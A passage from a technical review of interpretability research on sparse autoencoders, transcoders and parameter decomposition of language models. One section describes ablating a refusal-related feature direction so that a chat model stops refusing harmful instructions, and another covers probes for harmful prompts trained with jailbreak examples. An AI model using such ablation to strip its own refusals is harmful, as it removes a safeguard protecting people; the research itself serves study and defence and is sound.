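| Chat | Pile | 71 | 74.2% | 93.7% | 0.616 |

On each kind of text, the dictionary trained on the other kind gave a worse reconstruction than the dictionary trained on that kind. It explained about six percentage points less variance, even though it used more features per token.

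The last two columns measure how well each dictionary preserves the model's output. The Pile dictionary added 29% more loss than the chat dictionary on chat text, and the chat dictionary added more than twice as much loss as the Pile dictionary on the Pile. Both gaps look small as percentages of loss recovered, as gaps tend to when the baseline is a zeroed layer. Each row averages only 20 examples of 2,048 tokens, so the exact sizes of the gaps are uncertain.

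These averages don't show whether either dictionary contains anything about refusal. Earlier researchers had found a single direction in chat models that largely controls it. Kissane and colleagues calculated this direction from 64 pairs of instructions, using the activations at the last position:

r = average of x on harmful instructions − average of x on harmless ones

They passed the same activations through each autoencoder, recalculated the direction from the reconstructions, and compared it with the original. The chat dictionary's version was much closer. They also tried to build r from as few features as possible, and needed more than 32 features from the Pile dictionary to do better than a single feature from the chat dictionary.

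The best chat feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before the model would refuse. The closest feature in the Pile dictionary seemed to respond to mentions of harm in general, including words like "bomb" and "terrorists". Kissane and colleagues explain that text about bombs is fairly common on the web, but requests for a chatbot to help make one are much rarer, so a dictionary trained on the Pile is unlikely to learn a feature for them.

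To see whether the features were useful, they removed each feature's direction d from every activation c in the model:

c′ = c − (c · d)d

On 100 harmful instructions, removing the chat feature prevented more refusals than removing the Pile feature, and slightly more than removing r. The researchers read some of the answers to check that the model still worked, but didn't measure whether its general abilities suffered. Still, the two dictionaries differed by only about one percentage point in loss recovered on chat text, so no one could have predicted from that measure how differently they would perform here.

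The training text mattered more than the choice of model for reconstructing the refusal direction. The researchers tested this by training another pair of autoencoders on Qwen's base model, the version before the chat training that taught the model to refuse. The base-model dictionary trained on chat text reconstructed the refusal direction better than the chat-model dictionary trained on the Pile.

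Kissane and colleagues trained only one dictionary for each combination of model and text, so chance could account for some of the difference. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that dictionaries of 131,000 features, trained on the same part of Llama 3 8B and differing only in their random starting weights, shared just 30% of their features. Autoencoders of the type that Kissane and colleagues used were more stable than newer types, and the base-model results agree with the chat-model ones, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, a feature missing from one dictionary might appear in another trained on the same text.

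### What narrow dictionaries gain

If common concepts crowd out rare ones, one remedy is to train a separate dictionary for the rare ones. Muhamed, Diab and Smith did this for physics. They used 9,200 tokens of physics papers as a search query to find 13.9 million tokens of similar text in OpenWebText. They then took a general autoencoder for Google's Gemma-2b and continued training it on that text.

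The model predicted the text of physics papers better with the specialised dictionary spliced in than with a dictionary trained further on all of OpenWebText, when both had the same number of active features. The specialised dictionary also had features for more of the rare words in those papers.

Muhamed and colleagues also ran what they call an out-of-distribution test, on physics instructions, to check whether the dictionary had merely adapted to the style of academic papers. Training repeatedly on the original sample of papers improved results on papers but worsened them on instructions, probably because the dictionary was fitting the format of the papers. Both test sets are about physics, though, so the test can't show how well the dictionary works on other subjects, such as cookery or law. The chat dictionary's results on the Pile are better evidence of how much narrow training worsens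 performance on other text, although that dictionary was trained only on chat, with no general training.

Rare concepts can be crowded out within a specialised collection as well. Muhamed and colleagues therefore tried replacing the average loss with a tilted one:

(1/t) · log( average of e^(t·L) )

In the tilted loss, L is the loss on one example, and a larger t gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss. If nine examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, the ordinary average is 1.4, but the tilted loss with t = 5 is about 4.5. Training can then lower the tilted loss substantially only by reducing the loss on that one example. In the experiments, training with the tilted loss gave broader coverage of rare concepts but less precise control over each one.

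They also tested whether specialised features are useful for correcting a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. Its training data contained only male professors and female nurses, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The researchers specialised the autoencoders on text similar to five of the biographies, then ablated features that carried information about gender. Accuracy for the group the classifier served worst rose by 12.5%. However, they chose which features to ablate using a balanced dataset that included female professors and male nurses. Someone without such data would have to choose by inspecting the features and might not do as well.

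*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill et al., 2025) restricted training to clinical text, so that more of the dictionary's capacity went to medical features. Vigouroux and Sharkey note in their review of this work that both projects aimed to improve performance on the chosen domain. That aim is reasonable for studying how a model handles medical questions, but the resulting dictionary is not a list of what the network represents in general.

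Training on data that is too narrow may also cause problems. A reader of the post on refusal asked what would happen if researchers trained an autoencoder only on refusals. The reply, which was a guess, was that the dictionary would have more capacity than it needed and would use the surplus for odd combinations of features. Makelov and colleagues had seen something similar on the name task, where their task-trained dictionaries tended to split an attribute with only two values, such as the order of the names, into many features with no clear meaning.

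### Do the features work on unfamiliar prompts?

Researchers had good reason to hope that features would work well on new kinds of input. If features correspond to the variables a network uses, a detector built from a few of them should detect the right concept and ignore accidental patterns in its training data.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with detectors for harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B IT, a chat model. They compared two kinds of detector, or probe. An ordinary linear probe calculates a weighted sum of all the numbers in the activation vector. A sparse probe uses only the strengths of k features from an autoencoder:

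score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_k h_k + b

They trained the probes on about 4,000 prompts. Some of the harmful prompts included jailbreaks, additions meant to get past a model's refusals. Some of the harmless ones contained harmful text but asked only for its word count. The out-of-distribution test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with new jailbreaks and new harmless requests, such as to repeat a harmful text in capitals.

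The linear probe was almost perfect even on the new prompts, with an AUROC (the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one) of 0.999. A probe on a single feature couldn't fit even the training prompts well. With about 20 features, the sparse probes did nearly perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but distinctly worse on the new ones, the opposite of what the team had expected.

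They suspected the problem was the autoencoders' training data, which was ordinary pretraining text formatted as user prompts. Further training on real chat data helped, as it had for Kissane and colleagues, but closed only about half the gap to the linear probe. Training autoencoders from scratch on chat data gave similar results. Adding the probe's training prompts to the data made no significant difference, which suggests that making a concept more frequent isn't always enough for an autoencoder to learn a usable feature for it.

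They also trained linear probes on the reconstructions x̂ instead of the original activations. With the original autoencoders, this lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar kinds of prompt and by 0.048 on new ones. With the chat-trained versions, the score fell by 0.0024 and 0.039, respectively. Someone who tested the reconstructions only on familiar prompts would have concluded that almost nothing relevant was missing.

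Smith and colleagues can't tell which of three explanations is right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionaries may lack the right features. Accidental patterns may also have features as clear as those of the patterns that matter, in which case sparsity wouldn't make a probe more likely to use the patterns that matter. Because of this and similar findings, the team lowered the priority of fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, though they didn't call the method useless.

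Other studies mostly found similar results. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on a wide range of datasets. The probes that used sparse autoencoder features rarely won, and mainly when many of the training labels were wrong. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they warn that a lower reconstruction error may be a poor guide to usefulness. Newer autoencoders had steadily improved both reconstruction and the model's loss for a given number of active features.

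*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* tests whether features can identify questions that a model can recognise as answerable. Ordinary probes did better than features within a domain, but the features' results were inconsistent across domains. One successful transfer would therefore be weak evidence that the feature works elsewhere.

The DeepMind team did find one practical use for the features, which was spotting flaws in its datasets. In an early version of the experiment, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, and the harmful prompts were all instructions. The team corrected this and similar accidents before the final comparison, and the corrections probably helped the linear probe as well. The team might not have noticed the question marks without a dictionary, but Kantamneni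 and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by looking at the pretraining text to which an ordinary linear probe gave its highest scores.

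## How faithful are decompositions fitted and scored on broad training data?

If fitting a decomposition to narrow data identifies the wrong parts, researchers can instead fit it to the text the network was trained on. Bushnaq and colleagues, a team led from the AI company Goodfire, did this for a whole language model in 2026. They trained and decomposed the model on the Pile, then tested the decomposition on held-out text from the same collection. The decomposition predicts text almost as well as the model when all its components are kept, but clearly worse when only those it marks as needed are kept. An adversary that chooses which of the other components to remove can completely ruin its predictions.

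### Splitting the weights

Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, splits each weight matrix into rank-one components, the column-times-row pieces from the first section. Each component reads from the incoming vector along the direction set by its row and writes along the direction set by its column. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, because a network that stores overlapping features may also fit more mechanisms into a matrix than it has dimensions.

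The components only approximate the original matrix W, so a leftover component makes up the difference:

Δ = W − Σ U_c V_cᵀ

With Δ included, the sum is exact by definition. But Δ can be any matrix, so the network's real mechanisms could end up in it. To prevent this, the method treats Δ as never needed and trains it to be small.

The companion network, a transformer, takes in the activations entering all the matrices and predicts each component's causal importance g at every position in the text. Going by its listed dimensions, it has about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. This gives it a lot of capacity for choosing components, and the choice can itself do some of the computing, as the pruning masks did in Drori's nonsense task.

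Next, the researchers turn each importance into a mask m, which multiplies the component:

m = g + (1 − g) · r

Here r is any number from 0 to 1. Depending on r, a component's strength can be anywhere from g to 1, so a component with g = 1 always stays at full strength and one with g = 0 can be removed entirely. The researchers rebuild the weights from the masked components, run the network and measure the KL divergence from the original predictions. If the importances are right, no choice of r should change the predictions much.

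Nobody can try every r, so the researchers use two kinds of ablation. Random ablation draws each r at random. Adversarial ablation adjusts the r's step by step to make the KL divergence as large as possible. To save computing time during training, it takes only three steps per batch of text, starting from the r's it reached on the previous batch.

Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms:

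| Term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence when the adversary sets the masks |
| Random reconstruction | KL divergence when the masks are random |
| Importance | Marking many components as needed at one position |
| Frequency | Components that are needed on a large share of the text |
| Leftover | The size of Δ |

The importance term sums gᵖ over all components, and p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the term at first but about 0.4 by the end, so the term gradually becomes more like a count of the components in use.

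The frequency term encourages splitting components that combine two unrelated mechanisms. If the mechanisms are never active together, splitting them doesn't reduce the number of components needed at any position, so the importance term doesn't favor the split. The frequency term multiplies the number of times a component is used by the base-2 logarithm of one plus that number. A component needed at 1,000 positions has a penalty of 1,000 · log₂(1,001), or about 9,970. Two components needed at 500 positions each have a combined penalty of about 8,970, so splitting lowers the total.

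### A perfect score from a lookup table

The two reconstruction terms push the decomposition towards a strict rule. On any input, every subset of components that includes the needed ones should reproduce the network's output. One reason for this rule, given in an earlier section, is that removed parts can cancel out. Bushnaq and colleagues give another, using a made-up decomposition that breaks the rule.

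A decomposition can give exactly the right output on every training input, however broad the training data, and still be only a lookup table. It could have one simple component for each training input, which gives the right output on that input and is marked as needed only there. One more component, marked as never needed, would make the whole collection sum to the original weights. Each input would then need only one component. This decomposition can be built without looking inside the network, and it can't handle a new input.

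The smallest possible case shows which tests would catch it. Suppose a network has one weight, 2, and doubles whatever it receives. There are three training inputs, each with its own component of 2, and a leftover of −4 makes the sum correct:

| Components switched on for the first input | Total weight | Is the output right? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the needed one | 2 | Yes |
| The needed one and one other | 2 + 2 = 4 | No |
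| All three and the leftover | 2 + 2 + 2 − 4 = 2 | Yes |

The decomposition passes when everything else is removed and when nothing is removed. It fails only when some of the rest is removed, and the rule about subsets covers exactly those cases.

The rule also gives the condition under which explanations of single inputs combine into wider ones. Let S₁ be the components needed on input x₁, and S₂ those needed on x₂. Then a network that keeps both sets should still work on both inputs:

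f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₁) and f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂) ≈ f(x₂)

This follows because the extra components from S₂ are unneeded on x₁, so switching them on shouldn't matter, and the same holds the other way round. In the lookup table, two components together give a weight of 4, which is wrong for both inputs. If the condition holds, researchers can in principle merge explanations of prompts into explanations of tasks, and eventually of the whole network. Small errors could still add up over thousands of merges, and the researchers say it's unclear whether their decomposition is robust enough to handle that.

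Their circuits for two similar prompts suggest how merging might help. The adversarially pruned circuit for "her" after "The princess lost" has 150 components, and 95 of them are also in the circuit for "his" after "The prince lost". In a much smaller circuit for the prince prompt, pruned without an adversary, six components are enough to produce "his", and the same six also produce "his" after "The princess lost". The researchers take this as a hint that the model defaults to male pronouns unless something overrides that. The prince prompt alone wouldn't reveal the part of the model that overrides the default.

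A less extreme version of the lookup table is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. To test for it, the researchers repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many available components. The number of components in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. In transcoders trained on the same model, the number of features in use rose almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

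This is good evidence against splitting, but the method doesn't always find the same components. When the researchers ran it with different random seeds, the best matches between runs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5, both for the directions that components read and for those they write. Per-layer transcoders with their usual training reached 0.81. The researchers aren't sure how much this matters, since a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. But quite different sets of components can evidently score well on broad data.

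### What remains when most components go

The researchers did not decompose the embedding, which converts tokens to vectors and back and contains more than half of the model's 67 million parameters. They divided the other 24 matrices into 38,912 components, of which 9,972 stayed in use. On average, 205 components are needed at each position, or between eight and nine per matrix. The number needed per layer ranges from 19 in the second layer to 92 in the last.

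The researchers then measured cross-entropy loss on held-out Pile text:

| What is switched on | Loss (nats) | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components except the leftover | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed components, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only components with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only components with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
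| Every component scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing the components marked as unneeded raises the loss from 2.72 to 2.94, so they do make a difference. The geometric mean probability of the true next token falls from about 1 in 15 to 1 in 19. Random ablation raises the loss less because these components keep half their strength on average.

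The last column converts the loss into the share of pretraining compute the original model needed to reach it. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after 11.8% of its training, so a decomposition with that loss recovers 11.8% of the pretraining compute.

This is a much harsher measure than the percentage of loss recovered. In the first section's invented example, a reconstruction that added 0.25 nats recovered 95% of the loss because it was compared with a ruined model. Here, an increase of 0.23 nats is equivalent to losing 88% of the compute. Near the end of training, the loss falls so slowly that the last 0.01 nats of improvement take almost 18% of the compute.

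The steepness also makes it hard to compare models. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed every layer of their model and recovered 8–27%. The only other figure they know of is 10%, for replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features. They point out that comparing these figures assumes the two models were trained about equally efficiently. A small model trained for a very long time has a nearly flat loss curve, so a slight loss of accuracy is equivalent to removing a large share of its training compute.

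The researchers say that training directly on the lower rows would easily produce almost perfect scores, but the scores wouldn't show that the decomposition had captured more of the network. With only one permitted pattern of masks to satisfy, training could produce components that work only in that pattern, as in the lookup table.

### How hard should the adversary try?

For the final evaluation, the researchers gave the adversary a fresh start and many more steps than in training. It had to use the same settings for all 128 sequences in the batch, each 512 tokens long, and could weaken only components that the decomposition marked as not fully needed:

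| Adversarial steps | KL divergence from the original model (nats) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

At 20 steps, the network still writes text that makes some sense. At 160, the divergence is more than twice what it would be if the network gave every token in its vocabulary the same probability (at most 10.8 nats), so the ablated network must be giving almost no probability to tokens that are likely under the original. For comparison, randomly ablating a random selection of matrices gives a divergence of about 0.24.

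The researchers don't think a decomposition should withstand every attack. Suppose an input doesn't use 1,000 of a network's circuits, but superposition makes each of them add either 0.01 or −0.01 to some quantity. If the signs are random, the total is usually around 0.3, which the network can tolerate. But an adversary could remove the 500 or so negative contributions, leaving positive ones that add up to about 5. The output would change drastically even though none of the unused circuits was doing anything important.

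Making the adversary use the same settings across a batch limits this, but the 320-step attack still does very large damage on average across 128 sequences. That damage may depend on accidents of the particular batch, and trying the same settings on new text would help show whether it does. The researchers suspect that a much more robust decomposition is possible.

They suggest deciding how much robustness is enough by considering which ablations people would actually perform. For instance, someone might remove the components needed for biology and want the model to behave normally on everything else. That person is unlikely to pick the adversary's worst combination by accident. This standard is sensible, but it doesn't set a numerical threshold. Whether the row for 20 steps or the one for 320 is relevant depends on what the user plans to remove and which text the model must still handle.

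### Transcoders on the same model

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their decomposition with transcoders, which are trained to replace MLPs. They used per-layer transcoders and cross-layer ones, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the outputs of several. They replaced all four of the model's MLPs at once and measured how much the loss increased.

Parameter decomposition did better than the transcoders for a given degree of sparsity, whether sparsity was measured by active parts per module, active parts per MLP or the total number of parameters in use. But the transcoders were trained to match the output of each MLP, while the parameter decomposition was trained to match the model's final predictions, which is closer to what the test measures.

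When the researchers retrained the transcoders to match the final predictions too, the clear advantage disappeared. A new problem appeared in its place. With all four MLPs replaced, each transcoder can receive either clean inputs (the activations from the original model) or inputs that carry the errors of earlier transcoders. The results depended heavily on which kind it had seen in training:

| Substitute | Added loss on the kind of input used in training | Added loss on the other kind |
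|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders trained on clean inputs | 0.18 at best | about 2.9–3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on inputs with errors | 0.32 at best | about 1.6–2.2 |
| Parameter decomposition | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The researchers explain that a transcoder trained downstream of others learns to compensate for their mistakes. If an earlier transcoder always makes some number 0.1 too high, a later one can learn to subtract 0.1. If the later one is then given the original activations, it will subtract 0.1 from a number that was already right. It describes what the MLP would have to do to correct for these particular earlier transcoders, rather than what the MLP does.

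A third group of transcoders learned to replace one MLP at a time. These added only 0.13–0.19 nats individually but 0.56–0.99 when the researchers inserted all four. Parameter decomposition performed similarly across all conditions, probably because its training includes many patterns of partial ablation, but it wasn't the most accurate in every condition. On clean inputs, transcoders trained for that condition with 16 active features added about 0.23 nats, compared with 0.42 for parameter decomposition.

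All these transcoders were trained on 500 million tokens of the Pile, so broad text was not enough to prevent the problem. The input to a part of the network depends on both the text and the state of the rest of the network, so a test can use broad text and still cover only a narrow range of those states. The comparison isn't perfectly even, since the parameter decomposition was trained on about 13 billion tokens. More data might have helped the transcoders, but more text of the same kind wouldn't have produced the inputs that arise when the rest of the network is in a different state.

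Retraining the transcoders to match the final predictions as well made their features less coherent. The researchers gave a language model several texts on which a feature was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The model did worse on the retrained transcoders' features than on components from the parameter decomposition, which were about as coherent as the features of ordinary transcoders.

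### Substitutes in larger models

Much of the work on substitutes uses models larger than the four-layer one. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) describes a replacement model in which a cross-layer transcoder takes the place of all the MLPs in an 18-layer language model. Researchers use it to draw graphs of the computation on particular prompts. The results from the four-layer model are a reason to test any such substitute on both kinds of input, though they don't show that this larger substitute learned to compensate for its own errors.

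Another approach gives the substitute more capacity. A transcoder with 32 active features can only output combinations of 32 fixed directions, even if the MLP's outputs vary in 768 dimensions. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice*, replaced the features with small layers, or experts, only a few of which are active on each token:

y ≈ Σ aₙ Wₙᵀ z

Here z is a hidden layer as wide as the MLP's, Wₙ is the weight matrix of expert n, and the gates aₙ are mostly zero. Storing tens of thousands of full matrices would take too much memory, so all the experts share one matrix, and each rescales that matrix's outputs differently. For GPT-2 small, this allows 21,490 experts in the same total number of parameters as a transcoder with 24,576 features.

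Oldfield and colleagues trained these mixtures on 480 million tokens of OpenWebText, for four models with up to 3 billion parameters. At every level of sparsity, the mixtures preserved the model's loss better than transcoders did, and the loss stayed about the same however few experts were active. When they looked for individual experts that responded to topics such as news categories, the experts they found did about as well as transcoder features.

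The mixtures are more accurate partly because each part can do more. One active expert transforms the entire hidden layer, while one active transcoder feature only adds a multiple of a single direction. Counting each as one part hides this difference. Oldfield and colleagues also found that one shared expert tends to perform a common base transformation for all tokens, while the others specialise. If the shared expert accounts for most of the accuracy, the reconstruction could be excellent even though the readable experts explain little of it. Bushnaq and colleagues require components to be simple for a related reason: without that requirement, the whole network could count as a single component.

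Parameter decomposition has also been applied to larger models, but so far only to parts of them. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. Its method trains a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations alongside the decomposition, and each autoencoder feature switches one rank-one component on or off. The components have to reproduce the output of their own matrix, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through all the later layers.

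In the Gemma-2-2B matrix, a language model found the odd text out 62% of the time with these components and 20% of the time, no better than chance, with components from the adversarial method. Adding the new local objective to the adversarial method improved its results, so its low score seems to come at least partly from learning about a matrix deep inside the network from the final predictions alone.

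But Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that components withstand ablation in any combination, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. They also dropped the requirement that the components sum to the original weights. They mainly score how coherent and distinct the components are, and neither score can replace a test of faithfulness. For instance, the average overlap between the tokens on which two components were active fell from 0.44 to 0.03, but it would be zero in the lookup table with one component per input.

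### Individual behaviours behind the average

A failure on a rare behaviour barely changes an average over broad data. An error of 8 nats on one token in 1,000 adds only 0.008 nats to that average, less than the difference between 2.94 and 2.95 in the results above.

Rare mechanisms have one advantage here over rare concepts in a sparse autoencoder. About three quarters of the available components went unused, so common mechanisms left components available for rare ones. The training signal for a rare mechanism is still weak because the mechanism affects the average so little. Rarely active components are also harder to interpret. Bushnaq and colleagues used a language model to label only the 10,000 most frequently active components, because the rest had too few examples for reliable labels.

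Their study of closing brackets shows how a plain test can mislead even when the components come from broad data. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. The researchers found a circuit of 158 components for this prediction, including five in the output matrix of the second attention layer. They then removed those five in three different settings:

| Where the researchers removed the five components | Probability of ">" afterwards |
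|---|---|
| The original model | 0.015 |
| The circuit, with an adversary setting the other masks | 0.021 |
| The circuit, with everything outside it removed | about 1.000 |

The plain test in the last row suggests that this attention layer is irrelevant to the prediction, but the model's own prediction collapses without it. The adversary corrects the mistake, as it did for the princess prompt.

The choice of test data also mattered when the researchers used the decomposition to edit the model. They chose a component that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and changed the direction it writes to so that the model would predict "o" next and produce a surprised face. As a baseline, they trained a low-rank adapter (a small adjustment to the same weight matrix) on either 10 or 947 passages containing emoticons. They measured side effects on the 20 tokens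 before and after each emoticon, and on tokens from the whole dataset where the component wasn't needed.

The adapter trained on 947 passages beat the manual edit on both measures. The one trained on 10 passages beat it near emoticons, the setting it was trained on, but not across the dataset. Anyone who had checked only the text around emoticons would therefore have preferred the 10-passage adapter to the manual edit. The researchers admit that they picked this task because a few components seemed to handle it almost exclusively, so manual editing may not work as well on other tasks.

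## Can weights be decomposed on narrow inputs without misdescribing the rest?

Bushnaq and colleagues needed 400,000 training steps to decompose a model with only four layers. Someone who wants to know how a model handles a few prompts might hope to avoid most of that computation by decomposing the weights on those prompts alone. But as explained earlier, the components can then contain anything in the directions that the prompts don't use. One group of researchers used the prompts alone, and another added general text as a safeguard.

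### Two sentences about sport

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The model correctly predicts the last word of each. They used an earlier form of parameter decomposition, which ablates unneeded components at random and has no adversary.

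Only 96 components were active on the two sentences. This count slightly understates what the model uses, because an attention head with no active query or key components still attends equally to every position. Three components in the first layer's MLP were each specific to one athlete. Two were active on parts of Kobe Bryant's name, "obe" and "Bryant", and one on "Woods".

To see what these three do, the researchers edited the original model. For a component that reads along direction v and writes along direction u, both of length 1, they changed the weight matrix W to

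W − (uᵀWv) uvᵀ

The number in brackets is how strongly the original matrix connects v to u, and the edit removes that connection. This made the model much less likely to name the right sport for that athlete. For Bryant, editing both names had the largest effect, perhaps because "Kobe" suggests basketball by itself, while "Tiger" isn't usually a person's name. The edit worked in only one direction, since the model still completed "The most famous athlete in golf is" with "Tiger Woods".

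Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the network stores these facts. But the drop would be the same if the direction only identified the person and later layers looked up the sport. They acknowledge that researchers can edit a fact in a place where the network doesn't store it. In the Bryant example, the model still predicted basketball after they deleted the whole MLP where such an edit works best.

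They also checked the edits on 100 other facts, such as "The Moon orbits the Earth", and found little effect. This is better than checking only the two sentences, but short encyclopaedic statements are still a narrow distribution. The edit is also mild, because it takes its size from the original matrix and so can't subtract whatever arbitrary values the component has in unused directions. The read direction v could still have an arbitrary part, which would matter on other text.

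Narrow data caused a second problem, which Christensen and Smith noticed during training. Two sentences use so little of GPT-2 small that training can write new mechanisms into the spare components. A few components in the last layer could raise the logit of "golf", and the decomposition could then mark nearly everything in the earlier layers as unneeded. Such a decomposition would be accurate and very sparse, but would have nothing to do with how the model recalls the sport. They often saw signs of this, with too many active components in the last layer and very few elsewhere.

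As a remedy, they replaced only a random selection of the matrices with decomposed versions at each step. When the last layer is an original one, the decomposed earlier layers have to pass it the information it normally uses, so the shortcut fails. But the inputs are still the same two sentences, and the unused directions are as unconstrained as before.

### Adding general text to the training

Targeted parameter decomposition, the method of Vigouroux and Sharkey, constrains those directions by training on general text as well. The main change concerns the leftover component Δ, which has to stay small in the full decomposition. Here it can be any size and acts as a catch-all for everything that the chosen prompts don't use. During training, the method rebuilds each matrix as

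W′ = Σ mᵢUᵢVᵢᵀ + m_Δ Δ, where Δ = W − Σ UᵢVᵢᵀ

As before, a component's mask m can't go below its causal importance. One training step works like this:

1. Take a batch of target data (the inputs to explain) and an equally large batch of non-target data from the text the model originally learned from.
2. On the target batch, let an adversary choose the masks that do the most damage, with m_Δ anywhere from 0 to 1. The output must still match the original model's, so the components have to do the task without help from Δ.
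3. On the non-target batch, keep Δ fully on and draw the components' masks at random from their allowed ranges. The output must match here too.
4. Penalise causal importance on both batches, at double weight on the non-target one because fewer components are active there. Δ is exempt from the penalty.

The small matrix from an earlier section, W = [[2, 1], [0, 1]], shows why the second batch helps. The task uses only the input (1, 0), and here are two components that both get it right:

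| Component | Catch-all Δ | Output on (0, 1) with the component at strength m |
|---|---|---|
| [[2, −5], [0, 0]] | [[0, 6], [0, 1]] | (6 − 5m, 1) |
| [[2, 0], [0, 0]] | [[0, 1], [0, 1]] | (1, 1) |

The correct output on (0, 1) is (1, 1). The first component gives this output only at full strength, so on general text the decomposition must either produce errors or mark the component as needed and incur the penalty. The second component gives the correct output at any strength and incurs no penalty on this input. Training therefore favours the second component, which doesn't have the meaningless −5.

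Leaving everything in Δ would also fail, because the adversary would switch Δ off on the target batch. But a mechanism that the network uses only on general text can stay in Δ without penalty, so the method never has to break it down.

### One input out of five

Vigouroux and Sharkey illustrate the difference with the toy network that squeezes five inputs into two numbers and expands them again. With input 2 as the target, the new method gave one component for each matrix, and both resembled those from a full decomposition. The squeezing matrix's component had none of the arbitrary weights that appeared when they trained on input 2 alone.

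The network's third matrix, between squeezing and expanding, is a 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns whatever it receives. All five inputs pass through it, and a full decomposition finds two components that are always active and add up to the identity. When input 2 was the only target, the method found one component, which returns input 2's vector and gives zero for any vector at right angles to it.

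Suppose input 2's vector is (1, 0) and a neighbouring input's is (0.31, 0.95), 72 degrees away. The component is then [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and Δ is [[0, 0], [0, 1]]. For the neighbour, the component returns (0.31, 0) and Δ returns (0, 0.95), which add up to the correct output. So the component is an accurate part of the matrix, but nobody could tell from it that the whole matrix returns its input unchanged. When Vigouroux and Sharkey used inputs 1, 2 and 3 as the target, they recovered the full identity matrix.

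The same could happen with more interesting mechanisms. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition*, an introductory post, describes a hypothetical network that stores the time of day as an angle, like the hand of a clock, and adds three hours by rotating that angle. If every target prompt started from nine o'clock, one component that turns nine into twelve would be enough to reproduce the network's answers, and a researcher would mistake the general rule for a memorised fact.

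In a different toy network with 100 inputs, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted inputs 5, 10 and 15 and recovered exactly three components in the matrix they examined. These components stayed inactive on the other 97 inputs. The method needed room for as few as five components per matrix and took about 500 training steps, compared with at least 100 components and 2,500 steps for the full decomposition.

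### Removing and swapping two abbreviations

The main test on a language model used the 12-layer transformer trained on the Pile and the two Python prompts from earlier, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as". The targeted method found 248 components. Some mattered for the "np" completion, some for "pd" and the rest for both. Δ had absorbed everything that mattered for neither. Some of the shared components, including ones active at the start of every line, also mattered on general text.

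The researchers then removed the components specific to one prompt. The model could no longer complete that prompt, but its predictions on other text shifted by less than 0.01 nats of KL divergence. Changing a 50–50 prediction between two tokens to 57–43 is a shift of about 0.01 nats. By contrast, removing any component from the decomposition trained only on the two prompts had badly damaged the model's predictions on general text.

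Removing a component is a fairly weak test of whether it does what it seems to do. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore tried to rewire the model so that it would complete "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np". They chose two pairs of components in one of the later layers, one that copies information from the second-to-last token to the last and one that writes the output of the MLP. Within each pair, they swapped the write directions and left the read directions unchanged.

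The exchange needs a correction for strength. If component a has an activation of s_a on its own prompt, it writes s_a·u_a. For it to write what b normally writes on the other prompt, its new write direction has to be

u_a′ = (s_b / s_a) · u_b

If s_a = 2 and s_b = 3, the new direction is 1.5u_b, so the component writes 2 × 1.5u_b = 3u_b, as b did.

Both completions switched as predicted, including where the phrases occurred in real code. Training doesn't optimise for this kind of edit, and the researchers say they tried it on only these two pairs, so they didn't pick the best of many attempts. On most general text, the change was below 0.1 nats, even at positions where the model predicts "np" or "pd" for other reasons. They call these predictions essentially unchanged, which is a little generous for changes near the limit, since 0.1 nats is enough to turn 50–50 into about 71–29. Many tokens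 may be far below that limit, though.

The researchers also concede that short memorised phrases are a relatively easy target, and that removing knowledge about the world would probably take more work. The post *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* describes an edit to a broader ability. Its author could destroy a model's ability to predict German text by changing a single number, the strength of one German-related component. That model is also small, with 67 million parameters.

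### Extracting the part of a model that handles CSS

For a wider target, Vigouroux and Sharkey used CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. They decomposed the four-layer model from the previous section on the CSS files in the Pile, after removing the comments to avoid picking up mechanisms for English. This gave 1,638 components, compared with 9,972 in the full decomposition.

They estimate that the run took about 7% as much computing as the full decomposition. It used an eighth as many training steps, had far fewer components to train, and had a companion network with two layers instead of eight. At that rate, 14 targets of similar size would take about as much computing as decomposing the whole model once, so the approach saves computing only when a few targets are needed.

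The researchers say that the result matches and exceeds the full decomposition's accuracy. These are the figures behind that claim:

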